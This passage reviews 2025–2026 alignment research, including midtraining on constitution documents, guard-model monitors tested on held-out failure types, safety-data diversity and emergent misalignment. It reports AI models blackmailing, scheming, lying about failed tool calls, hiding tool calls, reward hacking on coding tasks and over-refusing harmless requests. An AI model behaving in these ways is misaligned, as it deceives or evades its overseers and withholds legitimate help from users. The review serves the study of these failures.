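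Anthropic's results with Claude are consistent with this. Training Claude on documents about its constitution and positive stories cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later RL.

### An outside test of the document method

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found the effect of documents much more fragile. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or picking the cheapest crew. They trained models on documents about one of these motives, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

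When the two motives later conflicted, a model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. The team then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases in which the assistant chose profit over the charter. The rate fell to 13%, even though the model had been trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. In conversation, its knowledge and endorsement of the charter were about the same as before, so a test of its stated values would have missed the change.

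The 164 examples could have this effect despite being only 2% of the total because they were the only ones that distinguished between the two motives. The other 98% fit both equally well. A few careless examples from a developer can therefore have a large effect if no others address the same conflict.

Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the demonstrations. The models fully learned the five demonstrated clauses, even without the charter documents. For the two missing clauses, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a Gemma model. These gains shrank when the team removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. In a second setting, with an invented programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as fine-tuning went on.

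The training method mattered too. With a newer Gemma model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 points after RL without written reasoning. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of such documents tend to disappear during reasoning training. But Anthropic found that its improvements survived RL. The RL tasks may explain part of the disagreement, since Anthropic used environments that reward harmlessness, whereas Baines and colleagues used assignments that fit either motive.

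Most of the results from Baines and colleagues come from one training run per condition in a simple fictional world. They copied public methods and expect AI companies to have better ones. Still, directly demonstrating a rule was the most reliable way to teach it in their experiments. Explanations helped a model extend what it had learned, but they didn't make up for missing or contradictory demonstrations.

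### Guard models trained on more kinds of failure

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe conversations, on a deliberately restricted dataset. To test the effect of diversity, they then evaluated the models on seven types of failure that the dataset excluded, such as lying about a failed tool call or flattering the user excessively.

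To see whether diversity helps, they added six of the seven types to the training data and tested the guard on the seventh. Some types resemble each other, so an improvement on the seventh could come from one similar type rather than from diversity. They therefore also trained six separate guards, each with only one of the added types, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. If the guard trained on all six types catches more than these guards do together, it must have learned something from the combination that they did not learn from the individual types.

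The table shows the share of unsafe conversations caught by guards based on Gemma 2 9B. Each guard's threshold allows false alarms on 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

| Type of failure left out | Restricted data | Any of six separate guards | One guard, six types added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
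| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

The mixture helped a lot with scheming and hidden tool calls, a little with sycophancy and hardly at all with insecure code. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other models and concluded that diversity helps with some new failures, but not reliably. Across all six models, the single guard beat the six separate ones in 19 of 42 comparisons. Detection of scheming improved every time, while detection of controlling behavior was always worse.

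This comparison probably understates the benefit of diversity. Each of the six separate guards can raise false alarms on 1% of safe conversations, so together they may raise them on up to 6%, which makes it easier to catch unsafe conversations. Compared with the original guard, the one trained on six added failure types did better in 37 of the 42 cases and worse in three. Some of that gain comes from similarities between the failure types, and some may come from having more data. A developer would still benefit from adding the extra types, but couldn't count on the resulting guard to catch an unforeseen type. The experiment tested classifiers, and an assistant that chooses its own actions may generalize differently.

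### Unfamiliar wording and formats

Smaller experiments outside Anthropic help separate the effects of varied wording, topic and format. *TRIDENT* (2025) compares safety datasets with more and less varied vocabulary but similar intentions and request styles. Models trained on either kind were safer than a model trained on neither, and those trained on the more varied wording were safest. This is some evidence that varied wording matters for refusals, even though Anthropic's prompt rewriting had no measurable effect on a model that already scored close to perfect on its test.

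*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines whether safety training carries over when the topic stays the same but the form of the answer changes. The model, Qwen3-VL, can answer a question about an image in words or by marking the location of something in the image. A harmful request might ask it to mark which of two strangers is the thief. Safety training on written answers hardly changed how often the model refused harmful marking requests. Training on marking requests increased refusals in both formats, but the model also refused 55% of the harmless questions in one test.

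Transfer between topics worked better. Training only on requests for direct harm raised the refusal rate on biased marking requests to 73.4%, and training only on bias raised the refusal rate on directly harmful requests to 78.5%. The bias-trained model refused only 25.6% on a further test that resembled neither kind of training. As with Claude 4, a dataset with many topics in a single format left a large gap.

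The number of categories also matters less than which ones are included. *HyperSafe* (2026) presents a system that restores safety to models after fine-tuning has weakened it. The system still worked when its developers removed up to four domains from its training data, but performed sharply worse when they removed more. Removing instruction-following data hurt performance the most, while removing other categories had little effect.

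One general example of a refusal was enough in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) to protect models against requests about fraud, malware and privacy violations. The method uses the example to find a direction in which to adjust a model that has already had safety training. The result suggests that refusals of different harms share a mechanism, but it doesn't show that one example could teach refusal to a model without safety training, let alone teach the judgment an agent needs.

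Harmless examples can matter as much as harmful ones. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that adding only 100 harmless examples greatly reduced unnecessary refusals. Attacks succeeded 4.0% to 7.3% of the time, comparable to the rate without the harmless examples. About 1,000 safety examples were enough for good results, so including harmless examples mattered more than the total amount of data.

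Removing all harmful content from training data can make a model less safe. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a model trained only on the safest text was easier to attack after fine-tuning on mathematics than one trained on the whole dataset. The paper suggests that the first model had seen too few unsafe patterns to recognize them. Adding example refusals and rewritten versions of the unsafe text helped, and the largest improvement came with moral education data. This fits Anthropic's finding about reasons, although the explanations here also added new content.

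### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on a narrow dataset sometimes changes a model's behaviour far outside the dataset's subject. OpenAI describes research in which models trained to write insecure code, or to cheat in realistic scenarios, began to behave badly in unrelated settings, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Anthropic's November 2025 study of cheating on programming tasks also found it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduces that setup with open models, because outsiders can't inspect Claude or its training environments.

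Good behaviour can also extend beyond the training data. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI by rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report improvements on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including in domains not covered in training and under adversarial pressure.

Behavior on unusual inputs depends on the whole training mix, including data not usually thought of as alignment data. A developer could cover every branch of a safety taxonomy and still get a badly behaved model because a coding environment rewards cheating, and no coverage score for the safety data would reveal the cause.
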